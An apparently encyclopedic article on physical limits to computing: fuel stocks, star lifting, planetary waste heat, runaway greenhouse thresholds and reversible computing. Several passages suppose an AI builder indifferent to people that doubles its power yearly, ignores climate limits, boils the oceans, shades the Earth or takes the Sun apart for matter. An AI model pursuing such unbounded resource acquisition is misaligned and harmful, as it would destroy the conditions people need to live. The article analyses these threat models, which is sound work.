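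Energy use may not have been growing exponentially. Gurovich fitted both a straight line and an exponential to world energy data from 1965 to 2024. The exponential grows by 2.01% a year and the line by 0.244 terawatts a year, and the data can't distinguish between them. If these trends continued, the deuterium would last about 1,000 years on the exponential and two million years on the line (calculated for this reference). Energy use would take more than 10¹⁵ years to reach the Sun's output on Gurovich's line, but would reach it around the year 4100 on the exponential trend in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026). *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) suggests that people may assume endless exponential growth because of the unusual decades after 1950, and that growth in energy use could fall to zero.

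The dates also present a physical problem. In the last year of the 15% scenario, people would use 7.5 × 10²² watts, about 430,000 times the sunlight reaching Earth (calculated for this reference). Well before then, they would have passed what Nachtrieb and Smith call the "Kelvin limit", at which waste heat raises the planet's surface to the boiling point of water.

If an AI built power plants for its own use, its growth would depend on how quickly its machines could make more machines, not on customers or electricity prices. That growth would be exponential until something ran short. Harry assumes that self-copying construction drones could double their numbers every year. If power supply also doubled every year from today's 20 terawatts, it would exceed the sunlight reaching Earth after 13 years, and the deuterium would run out after 34 (calculated for this reference, ignoring heat). So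 the model may suit the builder in this report better than it suits the human economy, although a one-year doubling time is only a guess.

### Taking fuel out of the Sun

The Sun is by far the largest store of hydrogen within reach, but in the 4.7 billion years or so before it starts to become a red giant, it will release only about 8% of the fusion energy in its remaining hydrogen (calculated for this reference). Star lifting is the proposal to remove some of that hydrogen. A builder could then fuse it elsewhere, at whatever rate it chose, or store it for later. Matter would then be the energy supply, so a builder short of energy would need more mass.

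Star lifting, or removing gas from a star, began as an idea for protecting Earth. The Sun slowly brightens as it ages, and losing mass would make it burn more slowly. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) traces proposals of this kind to 1985, when David Criswell described how to prolong the lives of stars. Hubert Reeves suggested that same year that people could use nuclear weapons to stir fresh hydrogen into the Sun's core. In one version of star lifting, which Harry describes, a Dyson swarm focuses sunlight on a small patch of the Sun's surface until the gas there is hot enough to escape.

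Lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface takes at least GM/R, or 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. (Harry's table gives a figure about ten times too low.) *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) uses this minimum and also cites a laser method that would take about a hundred times as much energy. A kilogram of solar gas is about 71% hydrogen and would yield 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules in a fusion reactor, which is over 2,000 times the minimum energy needed to lift it and over 20 times the energy the laser method would use. To match the Sun's output, a builder would have to lift and fuse about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, or 3% of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres (calculated for this reference). Scoggins and Kipping find that removing slightly less than this each year would lengthen the Sun's stable life by six to ten billion years.

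All of this depends on a reactor that can fuse ordinary hydrogen, because the lifted hydrogen can't be used as fuel without one. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligent AI, describes a specialized reactor that would capture almost all the fusion energy, but it doesn't explain how the reactor would work.

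Some people who write about superintelligent AI go further and expect it to take most of the Sun apart within 10,000 years, because the Sun contains nearly all the matter for several light-years around. Critics have objected that overcoming the Sun's gravity would take a huge amount of energy. Separating all of the Sun's matter would take about 3 × 10⁴¹ joules on top of the heat already in it, or 25 million years of the Sun's output. Doing it in 10,000 years would take about 2,500 times the Sun's present power. Fusing less than a thousandth of the Sun's hydrogen would supply the energy (all calculated for this reference), but it would be hard to build enough reactors and keep them cool.

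A better objection is that a builder looking for power would have little reason to dismantle the whole Sun. A thousandth of its hydrogen would supply as much energy as the Sun puts out in 74 million years (calculated for this reference). Supporters mostly want the rest as material for computers, which only makes sense if a machine with a star's worth of power would still be short of matter.

### How long the fuel would last

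The table shows how long each stock would last at three rates: present human energy use, the sunlight reaching Earth, and the Sun's whole output. The times, calculated for this reference, assume the builder can extract and burn all of the fuel. The stocks in the last three rows need reactors that no one knows how to build.

| Fuel | Energy (joules) | At 2 × 10¹³ W | At 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | At 3.8 × 10²⁶ W |
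|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil and gas | 6.4 × 10²³ | 1,000 years | 6 weeks | 2 milliseconds |
| Uranium ores, in breeder reactors | 9 × 10²³ | 1,400 years | 8 weeks | 2 milliseconds |
| Uranium and thorium in the continental crust | 1.2 × 10³¹ | 19 billion years | 2 million years | 9 hours |
| Deuterium in the oceans | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 25 billion years | 3 million years | 11 hours |
| All hydrogen in the oceans | 10³⁵ | 160 trillion years | 18 billion years | 8 years |
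| Helium and hydrogen in the giant planets | 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁹ years | 9 × 10¹⁵ years | 4 million years |
| Hydrogen in the Sun | 9 × 10⁴⁴ | 10²⁴ years | 2 × 10²⁰ years | 74 billion years |

Nothing on Earth could supply as much power as the Sun for more than about eight years, so a machine that used a star's worth of power would have to get it from the Sun or the giant planets. With working deuterium fusion plants, a machine on Earth could draw a hundred times the power of the sunlight reaching the planet, and its fuel would last about 29,000 years.

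## How fast could a planet get rid of the heat?

A machine that drew a hundred times the power Earth receives from sunlight would turn practically all of it into heat, which the planet would have to radiate into space. Its surface would settle at about 880 kelvin, or 610 °C, which is hot enough to glow a dull red (calculated for this reference). Today's chips automatically slow down at around 85 °C. A machine built from similar chips would have to run at far less power, even though nearly all of its fuel would still be in the sea.

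### Earth as a radiator

Earth has a surface area of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square meters. If it were black and had no atmosphere, it would radiate heat at the rate given by the Stefan-Boltzmann law, P = AσT⁴. The planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, which it must radiate along with any heat from fuel. The table, calculated for this reference, shows how much capacity that leaves for a computer running on deuterium from the oceans.

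| Surface temperature | Heat radiated | Left for the computer | Deuterium would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 K (−18 °C) | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W | nothing | – |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ W | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ W | 1.1 million years |
| 1,000 K | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ W | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ W | 17,000 years |
| 3,600 K | 4.9 × 10²¹ W | 4.9 × 10²¹ W | 100 years |

Sunlight alone would keep a bare Earth at 255 kelvin, but the real surface averages 288 kelvin because the atmosphere traps heat. At the other end of the table, 3,600 kelvin is roughly the temperature at which even very heat-resistant materials melt.

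On Earth, then, heat would limit the computer's speed long before fuel did. With the surface at the boiling point of water, the deuterium would last about a million years, and doubling the supply would not make the computer any faster.

### The Kelvin limit

Nachtrieb and Smith define the Kelvin limit as the energy use at which waste heat raises Earth's surface to 373 kelvin. If energy use grows at a rate r, the planet gets there after t = k/r years, where

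k = ln[(S/D₀) × ((373/T₀)⁴ − 1)].

S is the sunlight Earth absorbs, D₀ is present energy use, and T₀ is the planet's temperature before the extra heat. The paper's value for k is 10.0, which gives 1,000 years at 1% growth, 333 years at 3%, and 67 years at 15%. The last would be in the early 2090s.

Their k is 10.0 only if T₀ is 255 kelvin, the temperature of a bare Earth. In effect, they ignore the greenhouse effect and let the ground radiate straight into space. If T₀ is the actual 288 kelvin and the atmosphere keeps trapping the same share of the heat, k is 9.3 and the times become 310 years at 3% growth and 62 years at 15% (calculated for this reference). The correction is small because the growth is exponential. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, adds that 67 years is an upper bound, since Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached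 373 kelvin.

The bigger problem is that a hotter atmosphere would not go on trapping the same share.

### A ceiling made of steam

A warmer sea evaporates faster, and water vapor absorbs infrared. Once the air holds enough vapor, infrared from the ground can no longer escape, and nearly all the heat leaving the planet comes from a layer high in the atmosphere. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains why that layer stays at about the same temperature however hot the ground gets. Further warming adds steam at the bottom of the atmosphere but changes the upper part little.

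As a result, a wet planet can shed only about 300 watts per square meter, compared with the 240 that Earth sheds now. If sunlight and waste heat together exceed that, the surface keeps warming until it reaches about 1,400 kelvin, where it glows at wavelengths short enough to get through the steam. Climate scientists call this a runaway greenhouse, and Venus probably went through one.

Heat counts toward the runaway threshold whether it comes from above or below. Kane and Miles (2026), in *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*, study planets heated from inside as their stars' gravity flexes them, and they add this heat to the starlight. They put the threshold at 295 watts per square meter, the middle of a published range of 280 to 310. Earth could therefore absorb about 55 more watts per square meter, or 2.8 × 10¹⁶ watts over the whole planet. That is 1,400 times present human energy use but about a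 fifteenth of the Kelvin limit. Energy use would reach that level in about 240 years at 3% growth and 48 years at 15% (calculated for this reference).

The threshold depends on humidity and clouds. *Abrupt climate transition of icy worlds* (2018) gives 282 watts per square meter for pure water vapor and about 340 for air at 45% relative humidity. Clouds lower the second figure by about 30. Goldblatt and Watson warn that clouds in a hot, steamy atmosphere are poorly understood. But even a threshold of 340 watts per square meter would leave Earth room for only 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, less than an eighth of the Kelvin limit (calculated for this reference).

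Waste heat has to leave the planet, so it pushes the outgoing flow up toward the ceiling. Carbon dioxide instead warms the ground while the planet still radiates the same 240 watts per square meter, so Goldblatt and Watson think adding carbon dioxide is very unlikely to cause a full runaway.

The 373-kelvin row of the table therefore applies only to a dry Earth, or to one whose radiators stand above the water vapor.

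### Limits for a livable climate

The heat would endanger people well before it caused a runaway. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas puts the most heat that technology could release on Earth at about 10¹⁵ watts, which he calls a "fairly liberal estimate". He also cites speculation among climatologists that twice as much might melt the polar icecaps.

The figure holds up quite well. Spread over Earth's surface, 10¹⁵ watts is about 2 watts per square meter, a bit more than half the 3.7 watts per square meter added by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If a doubling warms the planet by 3 °C, a common central estimate, this much waste heat would warm it by about 1.6 °C (calculated for this reference).

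Freitas assumes a power density of 10⁷ watts per cubic meter for tiny robots. At that power density, the limit allows about 100 million tonnes of active machinery, or 10 kilograms per person. Earth has far more building material than that.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) considers self-copying machines that turn all living matter into more of themselves. At 100 megajoules for each kilogram they build, machines that warmed the planet by only 4 °C would need about 20 months to convert it all. Faster machines would produce enough heat to be detected. The 4 °C corresponds to about 10¹⁶ watts in a formula that, as Freitas notes, leaves out greenhouse gases. With the climate sensitivity used above, 10¹⁶ watts would cause about 16 °C of warming (calculated for this reference, and only a rough guide for so large a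 change).

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, find that waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if a technological civilization's energy use grew by 1% a year. One danger is that the planet would slowly lose its water, because sunlight splits water vapor in the stratosphere and the hydrogen escapes into space. In Goldblatt and Watson's simple model, the stratosphere holds about 21 times as much water vapor when the surface is at 330 kelvin as when it is at 290 kelvin.

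Solar power would add less heat than fusion for the same amount of electricity, but on a planetary scale it still wouldn't be safe, because panels are dark and absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar power thermodynamically safe because it only redirects heat that was already arriving, but that would be true only if panels reflected as much light as the ground beneath them. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that making all land as dark as the sea would add 5 watts per square meter averaged over the planet, or 2.6 × 10¹⁵ watts. Panels that dark, covering all the land at 20% efficiency, would deliver about 5.5 × 10¹⁵ watts of electricity. The additional heat would therefore be almost half the electrical output, and more than twice Freitas's limit (calculated for this reference).

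An AI indifferent to people would have no reason to stop at any of these limits. If its power supply started at 20 terawatts and doubled every year, it would pass Freitas's 10¹⁵ watts in less than six years, the runaway threshold in ten and a half, and the Kelvin limit in about fourteen and a half (calculated for this reference). The climate would become dangerous for people several years before heat began to slow the machine.

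### How large a computer can cool itself

A computer could also fill a whole planet instead of covering its surface. Anders Sandberg, who has written about very large computers for many years, works out the cooling in the essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* Take a solid sphere of radius R that produces P watts of heat in every cubic meter, and assume that the heat moves easily to the surface. The sphere produces (4/3)πR³P watts and radiates 4πR²σT⁴. If these are equal,

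R = 3σT⁴/P.

This is the largest sphere that can keep its surface at temperature T without extra cooling. The table uses Sandberg's heat densities. The radii at 300 kelvin are this reference's own calculations and assume that no heat comes in from outside.

| Material | Heat per cubic meter | Largest radius at 3,600 K | Largest radius at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chip | 10⁸ W | 29 cm | 0.014 mm |
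| Quantum-dot logic, a proposed kind of circuit | 62,000 W | 460 m | 2 cm |
| Human brain | 14,300 W | 2 km | 10 cm |

A ball of working brain tissue floating in space could be only slightly larger than a real brain before it overheated. An Earth-sized sphere at 300 kelvin could produce only 0.2 milliwatts of heat per cubic meter, about 66 million times less than the brain does (calculated for this reference). Volume grows with the cube of the radius and surface area only with the square, so the larger a solid computer is, the less active each part must be.

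A hotter sphere can be much larger. Doubling T allows sixteen times the radius and 4,096 times the volume. If every cubic meter does C operations per second, the total is 36πσ³T¹²C/P³. (The essay's 108π is a mistake.) But the gain from doubling T requires 4,096 times as much material, so it doesn't help a builder with one planet.

### When pipes crowd out processors

Pumping coolant through the sphere brings the heat out faster, but the pipes take up space. Let V be the volume of processors within a distance R of the center, and X the heat that one square meter of pipe can carry outward. All the heat produced within R has to cross the shell at R, so pipes occupy PV/X of the shell's area and processors get the rest:

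dV/dR = 4πR² − PV/X.

For a large sphere, the solution approaches V = 4πR²X/P. The volume of processors then grows only as fast as the surface area, so their share of the total volume, 3X/(PR), shrinks as R increases.

Sandberg considers a sphere one kilometer in radius that contains quantum-dot logic and cooling pipes that carry 100,000 watts per square meter. By his formula, processors would take up about 20 million cubic meters, or 0.5% of the sphere, and pipes would fill nearly all the rest. (The essay's figure of 7.7 million does not follow from its formula.) If the logic gave off a thousandth of the heat, as slow reversible machines might, processors could fill 86% of the sphere.

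Pipes also only carry the heat to the surface. The full-speed version would produce 1.25 × 10¹² watts, and its bare surface would have to be at about 1,150 kelvin to radiate that much. Radiators at 300 kelvin would need to cover 2,700 square kilometers, more than 200 times the area of the sphere (calculated for this reference). Sandberg concludes that planet-sized computers would be reversible or would consist mostly of passive storage. That seems right for a solid ball, but a builder that could spread its processors thinly behind enormous radiators would not be limited to those designs.

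### Why a heat-limited machine should run hot

Suppose the builder has a fixed area A to radiate from, plenty of fuel, and hardware that works at the Landauer limit. The area sheds AσT⁴ watts and each erasure costs kT ln 2, so the number of erasures per second is

N = AσT⁴ / (kT ln 2) = AσT³ / (k ln 2).

For a radiator of fixed area, the number of erasures per second it can support grows as the cube of its temperature. A radiator the size of Earth's surface, shaded from the Sun, could support 8 × 10³⁷ erasures per second at 300 kelvin and 1.4 × 10⁴¹ at 3,600 kelvin, or 1,728 (12³) times as many (calculated for this reference).

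The chips can be cooler than the radiator. An ideal refrigerator could move heat from chips at 350 kelvin to a radiator at 1,000 kelvin, using 1.9 joules of work for each joule it removed. The radiator would have to shed that work as heat too, but it would shed 67 times as much heat per square meter as a radiator at 350 kelvin, so the same area could serve 23 times as many chips (calculated for this reference). The gain is again the cube of the temperature ratio. Real refrigerators are less efficient, so the real gain would be smaller.

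Each erasure takes more energy at a higher temperature, so a hotter computer gets fewer erasures from the same fuel. At 3,600 kelvin, the oceans' deuterium would last a century and power about a tenth as many erasures in total as at 373 kelvin (calculated for this reference). Heat also causes errors. According to figures Freitas quotes, a force sensor ten nanometers across gives a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at 300 kelvin, 3% at 500 and 16% at 1,000. Correcting those errors would take extra hardware and energy.

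A builder on Earth might accept both drawbacks, since it would have enough fuel for a million years but no additional surface to radiate heat from. The best temperature for the machine could easily be hundreds of degrees higher than people can survive.

### Boiling the oceans

Until the planet reaches its new temperature, the oceans can absorb heat that the machine cannot yet radiate. They hold 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms of water. Warming it all from 4 °C to 100 °C takes about 5 × 10²⁶ joules, and turning it into steam takes another 3.1 × 10²⁷, or about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules in total. Fusing the oceans' deuterium could release more than 4,000 times that much energy (calculated for this reference, using the properties of water at ordinary pressure).

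As the oceans boiled, the steam would raise the air pressure and with it the boiling point. Goldblatt and Watson note that some liquid would remain until the surface reached 647 kelvin, above which liquid water and steam are no longer distinct. The energy needed to boil the oceans away is of the same order as if they boiled at a constant 100 °C.

A computer releasing 10¹⁸ watts could use the oceans as a coolant for about 114 years, and one releasing 10¹⁹ watts could do so for about 11. At 10¹⁸ watts, the sea would warm by about 5.5 °C a year if the heat mixed evenly, though the surface would actually warm much faster than the deep water.

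If a builder's power supply doubled every year, the oceans would absorb enough heat for growth to continue for roughly 11 years past the runaway threshold. By the time the last water evaporated, the builder would be using almost 3,000 times as much power as at that threshold (all calculated for this reference).

Once the oceans had boiled, the builder would be worse off than before. The coolant would be an atmosphere of steam about 260 times as heavy as the present air, and it would let out only about 300 watts per square meter until the ground reached 1,400 kelvin. Losing an ocean's worth of water to space takes a few hundred million years, by the estimate Goldblatt and Watson cite. Boiling the oceans makes sense mainly for a builder that is in a great hurry and expects to have most of its machines elsewhere by the time the steam becomes a problem. If it could build in space almost as quickly,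 it would gain very little by boiling them.

### Shade and radiators

Letting in less sunlight would make room for more heat on the ground. Goldblatt and Watson discuss a proposal for millions of small sunshades between Earth and the Sun that would block 1.8% of the light. That would free up about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or twice Freitas's limit. Blocking all sunlight would let a wet Earth shed 1.5 × 10¹⁷ watts of the machine's own heat without a runaway (both calculated for this reference). Freitas dismisses giant sunscreens because they would devastate photosynthesis, a good reason for people to reject them but not one that applies to the AI assumed here.

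Another option is to put the radiators where steam can't block them. Nearly all water vapor is now in the lowest 20 kilometers of the atmosphere, so radiators on very tall towers could radiate directly to space, although the moist layer would rise as the planet warmed. Radiators in orbit would be harder to supply. A kilogram of steam carries about 2.7 megajoules of heat, but putting a kilogram of water into low orbit takes at least 33 megajoules (calculated for this reference). The coolant would therefore have to circulate in a closed loop that recovered the energy on the way down, and nobody has built anything close to that.

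### Moving the computers off the planet

Putting the computers in orbit along with their radiators would be simpler. Zhu and Zhu describe space as a "thermal quarantine zone" for computing, but they point out that rocket launches also heat the Earth, so each satellite has to run long enough to offset the heat from its own launch. Using the figures given earlier for Starship and a satellite of 40 kilograms per kilowatt, that takes about five months.

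A more pessimistic follow-up paper, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), argues that low orbit cannot relieve Earth's heat on a meaningful scale, because radiating heat into a vacuum is inefficient and launches use so much energy. Neither reason is convincing, since Earth also loses heat only by radiation, and five months is short compared with the life of a satellite.

At planetary scale, though, computers in low orbit could overheat Earth. Seen from 600 kilometers up, Earth fills about 30% of the sky. If satellites there gave off 10¹⁸ watts equally in all directions, 3 × 10¹⁷ watts would land on Earth, about ten times the amount needed for a runaway greenhouse. Turning the radiators edge-on to the planet would reduce this. From geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometers up, the share reaching Earth falls to 0.6%, but that heat would still be several times Freitas's limit.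 From the distance of the Moon, the share would be less than a hundredth of a percent (all calculated for this reference).

Radiating 10¹⁸ watts would also take an area about four times the surface of the Earth. This assumes a net output of about 500 watts per square meter, which *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives for a realistic radiator at 350 kelvin. A machine in orbit also has no ocean to absorb heat if its cooling fails. In the same paper's example, a 25-kilogram module producing 5 kilowatts uses up a 25-degree safety margin about a minute after losing cooling.

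At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the satellites would weigh 4 × 10¹⁶ kilograms. Launching them from Earth on rockets like Starship would release about 1.3 × 10²⁵ joules, enough to warm the oceans by more than 2 °C (calculated for this reference). A builder could avoid most of this heat by making the satellites from material on the Moon or asteroids. But it would have no reason of its own to care how much heat reached the Earth, so the climate could depend on whether it found building elsewhere more convenient.

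## Does reversible computing remove the limits on energy and heat?

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can in principle work without erasing any. Reversible computing uses only steps that the machine can undo. Known physics sets no minimum heat for such a step, so if heat were the limit, a planet-sized reversible computer could do far more computing than an irreversible one. Real reversible steps still release some heat, and they release less only if they run more slowly. Maintaining the same throughput at slower speeds would require more hardware, and therefore more matter.

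### A gate that works in both directions

An AND gate with random inputs loses an average of 1.19 bits of information per operation, which releases at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at 300 kelvin (calculated for this reference).

The computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli invented a gate in 1980 that does the same job without losing anything. It has three inputs, a, b and c. It passes a and b through unchanged and flips c if a and b are both 1. If c starts as 0, the third output is a AND b:

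| Input (abc) | Output (abc) |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 010 | 010 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 110 | 111 |

The four outputs are all different, so each comes from only one input. A second Toffoli gate connected to the outputs restores the original three bits. If c starts as 1, the third output is 0 only when a and b are both 1. This function, called NAND, is enough to build any logic circuit, so Toffoli gates can compute anything ordinary gates can.

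The drawback is that the gate needs a blank bit for its answer and leaves copies of a and b that the program may no longer need. A long calculation would fill the memory with these leftovers, and erasing them would release at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit as heat.

### Compute, copy, run backwards

Landauer noticed that a computer could save all the information it would otherwise discard. He thought this only postponed the problem, because the machine would have to clear its memory before reusing it. In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a machine can clear this saved information by reversing the calculation that produced it.

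Suppose a machine is testing whether 91 is prime. It divides by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and records every intermediate result in a history. The last division leaves no remainder, so the answer is no. The machine copies this answer into blank memory, which loses no information because it can undo a copy by comparing it with the original. Then it runs the calculation backwards. Each entry in the history shows which step to undo, and undoing the step blanks the entry. The machine ends up with 91 and the answer "no", and the rest of its memory is blank again.

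In Bennett's scheme, a reversible machine takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps to run a program of n steps whose answer is l symbols long. A factor of two comes from splitting each original step into two simpler ones, so the reversible machine does about twice the work of the original. It also has to keep its input, unless the answer determines the input, in which case a longer version of the procedure can clear it.

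Memory is the bigger problem, because the history needs an entry for every step. For a program that runs for a trillion steps and uses a million memory cells, Bennett's remedy would divide the run into 1,000 segments of a billion steps each. After each segment, the machine saves a snapshot of its working memory and runs the segment backwards to clear the history. The history then never exceeds a billion entries, and the snapshots take up another billion cells, so the extra storage is 500 times smaller than a full history would require. When the program finishes, the machine copies the answer and reverses the whole sequence to clear the snapshots. In total, it performs every step of the original program four times, twice forwards and twice backwards.

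In 1989 Bennett published a nested version, in which the machine also clears old snapshots along the way and recreates them when it needs them. According to *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017), a program with n steps and s memory cells then takes on the order of n^(1+ε) steps and s log n cells. The programmer can make ε as small as they like, but a smaller ε requires more memory.

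To get through k blocks, the machine runs all k forwards and then k − 1 backwards to clear the intermediate snapshots. With m levels of nesting, it runs (2k − 1)^m segments where the original program ran k^m, and it holds at most m(k − 1) + 1 snapshots at once. The table, calculated for this reference, applies these formulas to a program of about a million segments (2²⁰). The step counts include running each segment backwards to clear its own history.

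| Levels of nesting | Most snapshots held at once | Steps, compared with the original program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 4 times |
| 2 | 2,047 | 8 times |
| 5 | 76 | 55 times |
| 20 | 21 | 6,650 times |

Two levels seem worthwhile, since they reduce the number of snapshots about 500-fold and only double the work. The main open problem in *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* is whether another method could keep both time and memory close to those of the original program. The throughputs in the rest of this section count every step, so the useful work would be perhaps four to eight times less.

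### Why slower steps release less heat

A program that erases nothing avoids the Landauer limit, but the hardware can still waste energy. In an ordinary chip, a gate charges a capacitor by connecting it to a supply at the full voltage V. This wastes ½CV² as heat, where C is the capacitance, no matter how long the charging takes. When the chip later discharges the capacitor to ground, it loses the stored energy too.

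An adiabatic circuit, the electronic form of reversible computing, raises the supply voltage gradually instead. If charging takes a time t, the current is CV/t. A current I flowing through a resistance R produces heat at the rate I²R, so the total over the time t is

heat = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV².

Taking twice as long to charge the circuit therefore halves the heat. If t is a hundred times RC, the circuit loses a fiftieth of the energy a conventional gate would lose on charging. Afterwards the supply voltage falls just as gradually, and the charge flows back into the supply for reuse.

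The charge can flow back only if the circuit has a path for it, and that path is gone once the circuit keeps no record of its earlier state. Thornton (2026) points out in *RENESIS* that when an adiabatic gate erases a bit, it therefore loses the full CV² of switching energy, about a million times the Landauer limit. So reversible logic would be useful long before chips came close to that limit.

Heat and speed are related in the same way in chemistry. Bennett's example is RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes from DNA into RNA. Random thermal motion moves it forwards and backwards along the DNA, and a backward step undoes the last forward one. A small chemical driving force makes forward steps slightly more common. If each step dissipates an energy e much smaller than kT, the enzyme copies at about e/kT of its maximum speed. A machine that dissipated a hundredth of kT per step would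 run at about a hundredth of full speed.

In theory, a computer made of frictionless billiard balls could avoid this trade-off, running at full speed without releasing heat. In *Conservative Logic*, Fredkin and Toffoli (1982) described a design in which the balls bounce off fixed mirrors and each other, with a ball standing for 1 and its absence for 0. But Bennett (1982) calculated in *The Thermodynamics of Computation* that each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's path, so even the changing gravitational pull of turbulent gas in nearby stars would scramble the balls within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the balls' paths would release heat. Bennett therefore considered computers driven by random thermal motion more realistic, although their heat approaches zero only as their speed does.

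### More matter, same heat

Suppose a machine has N devices that each perform f operations per second and lose cf joules per operation, where c is a constant that depends on the design. Each device then gives off cf² watts, and the heat from the whole machine is

P = Ncf².

Its throughput is Nf. Solving the first equation for f gives f = √(P/Nc), and multiplying by N gives

throughput = √(NP/c).

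If an irreversible machine has reached its heat limit, adding hardware doesn't increase its throughput. A reversible machine can still compute more, but it needs matter to build more devices. With four times as many devices, each running at half speed, it does twice as much computing and gives off the same heat.

Heat still limits the computer along with matter. Doubling either the hardware or the heat budget raises throughput by 41%, so a builder would want more of both. An operator with enough computing could instead use extra hardware to save electricity. In an interview with FirstPrinciples, Hannah Earley, co-founder of the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing, says halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. Two slow chips could then do the work of one fast chip on half the power.

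A larger example is a machine that gives off 10¹⁵ watts, Freitas's limit for heat released on Earth. The assumed energy loss per device is 0.65 femtojoules per operation at a billion operations per second, the same as for the fast gate described earlier, and proportionally less at lower speeds. The assumed mass of a device and its wiring is 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, about that of a cube of silicon 0.75 micrometers across. The table was calculated for this reference and leaves out errors, leakage and all other hardware.

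| Devices | Operations per second, each | Total throughput | Heat per operation, as a multiple of the Landauer limit at 300 K | Mass of devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1 billion | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | 230,000 | 1.5 × 10⁶ kg |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 10 million | 1.5 × 10³² | 2,300 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ kg |
| 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 100,000 | 1.5 × 10³⁴ | 23 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ kg |
| 1.5 × 10³³ | 1,000 | 1.5 × 10³⁶ | 0.23 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ kg |
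| 6 × 10³⁹ | 0.5 | 3 × 10³⁹ | 0.0001 | 6 × 10²⁴ kg (the whole Earth) |

With the same heat budget, an irreversible machine with perfect gates could perform at most 3.5 × 10³⁵ erasures per second at 300 kelvin. The machine in the fourth row exceeds that figure with less than a millionth of the Earth's mass. The machine in the last row does two billion times as much computing as the one in the first row. The fast gates in the first row would need 2 × 10²⁴ watts to match it, about 16 million times the power Earth absorbs from sunlight (calculated for this reference).

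Fuel would also last longer, because a reversible computer would use less energy per operation the more slowly it ran. The deuterium in the oceans could supply 10¹⁵ watts for about 500 million years (calculated for this reference).

This is a mixed blessing for people, because a reversible machine could do an enormous amount of computing without overheating the climate, but its builder would always have some use for more atoms. The returns do diminish, since going from the fourth row to the fifth takes four million times as much matter and yields only 2,000 times as much computing.

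### Earley's bound

Before co-founding Vaire, Earley worked out in *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) how the best possible throughput grows with a machine's size. In a region with surface area A and volume V, power and heat have to cross the surface, and each square meter can carry only so much, so the power P grows with A. The number of devices N grows with V. By the formula √(NP/c), a reversible machine's throughput then grows as √(AV). An irreversible machine's throughput grows only as A, because heat limits it even when there is room for more devices.

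Michael Frank, an engineer who has worked on reversible computing for decades, had already found this scaling for adiabatic machines. Earley proves that no design can beat it, whether classical or quantum. For a machine that jiggles forwards as Bennett described, the bound is

throughput ≤ √(PG/2kT),

where G counts all the steps that its parts take per second in either direction.

Earley gives the example of a sphere one meter in radius that can shed 500 watts per square meter and is full of parts ten nanometers across, each taking one step per second. The heat budget would allow about 40% of those steps to be net progress. In a sphere the size of the Earth, the share would be only 0.017%, and each part would make one net step about every hour and a half. The whole machine would still make 1.8 × 10⁴¹ net steps per second. An irreversible machine of the same size, with perfect gates at 300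 kelvin, could perform 9 × 10³⁷ erasures per second, about 2,000 times fewer (figures for the Earth-sized machines calculated for this reference). If the parts stepped a million times faster, the reversible machine's lead would grow another thousandfold.

The bound applies to a machine of limited density that runs continuously on outside power. The area in the formula is that of the smallest convex surface enclosing the machine, because heat from a deep fold or between two fins still has to cross that surface to escape. A builder could increase the area by spreading the same matter over a larger region. At the density of water, gravity would not interfere with the scaling until the machine's radius reached 2.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, when it would be about to collapse into a black hole.

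Two other assumptions are more doubtful. One is that the devices are independent, because most useful programs need them to exchange results. When two slowly jiggling processors have to wait for each other, they can lose so much time that, in the worst case, throughput again grows only with the area. The second part of *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) covers this problem. Earley expects it to be smaller in quantum machines, because fewer of their parts are active at once and those parts move steadily forwards.

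The main derivation also counts only the heat from computing itself. Some losses do not vanish at low speed, and Earley notes that they would grow with the machine's volume and eventually bring back the area limit. The smaller those losses are, the larger a reversible machine can get before that happens.

Sandberg reaches a similar result by a different method in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* He calculates that running quantum-dot logic at 3% of full speed cuts its heat by a factor of a thousand, so the largest sphere that can cool itself grows from 470 meters in radius to 470 kilometers. The larger sphere contains a billion times as much matter and radiates a million times as much heat. By √(NP/c), its throughput should be √(10¹⁵), or about 32 million, times the smaller sphere's. Sandberg's scaling gives the same figure (both calculated for this reference).

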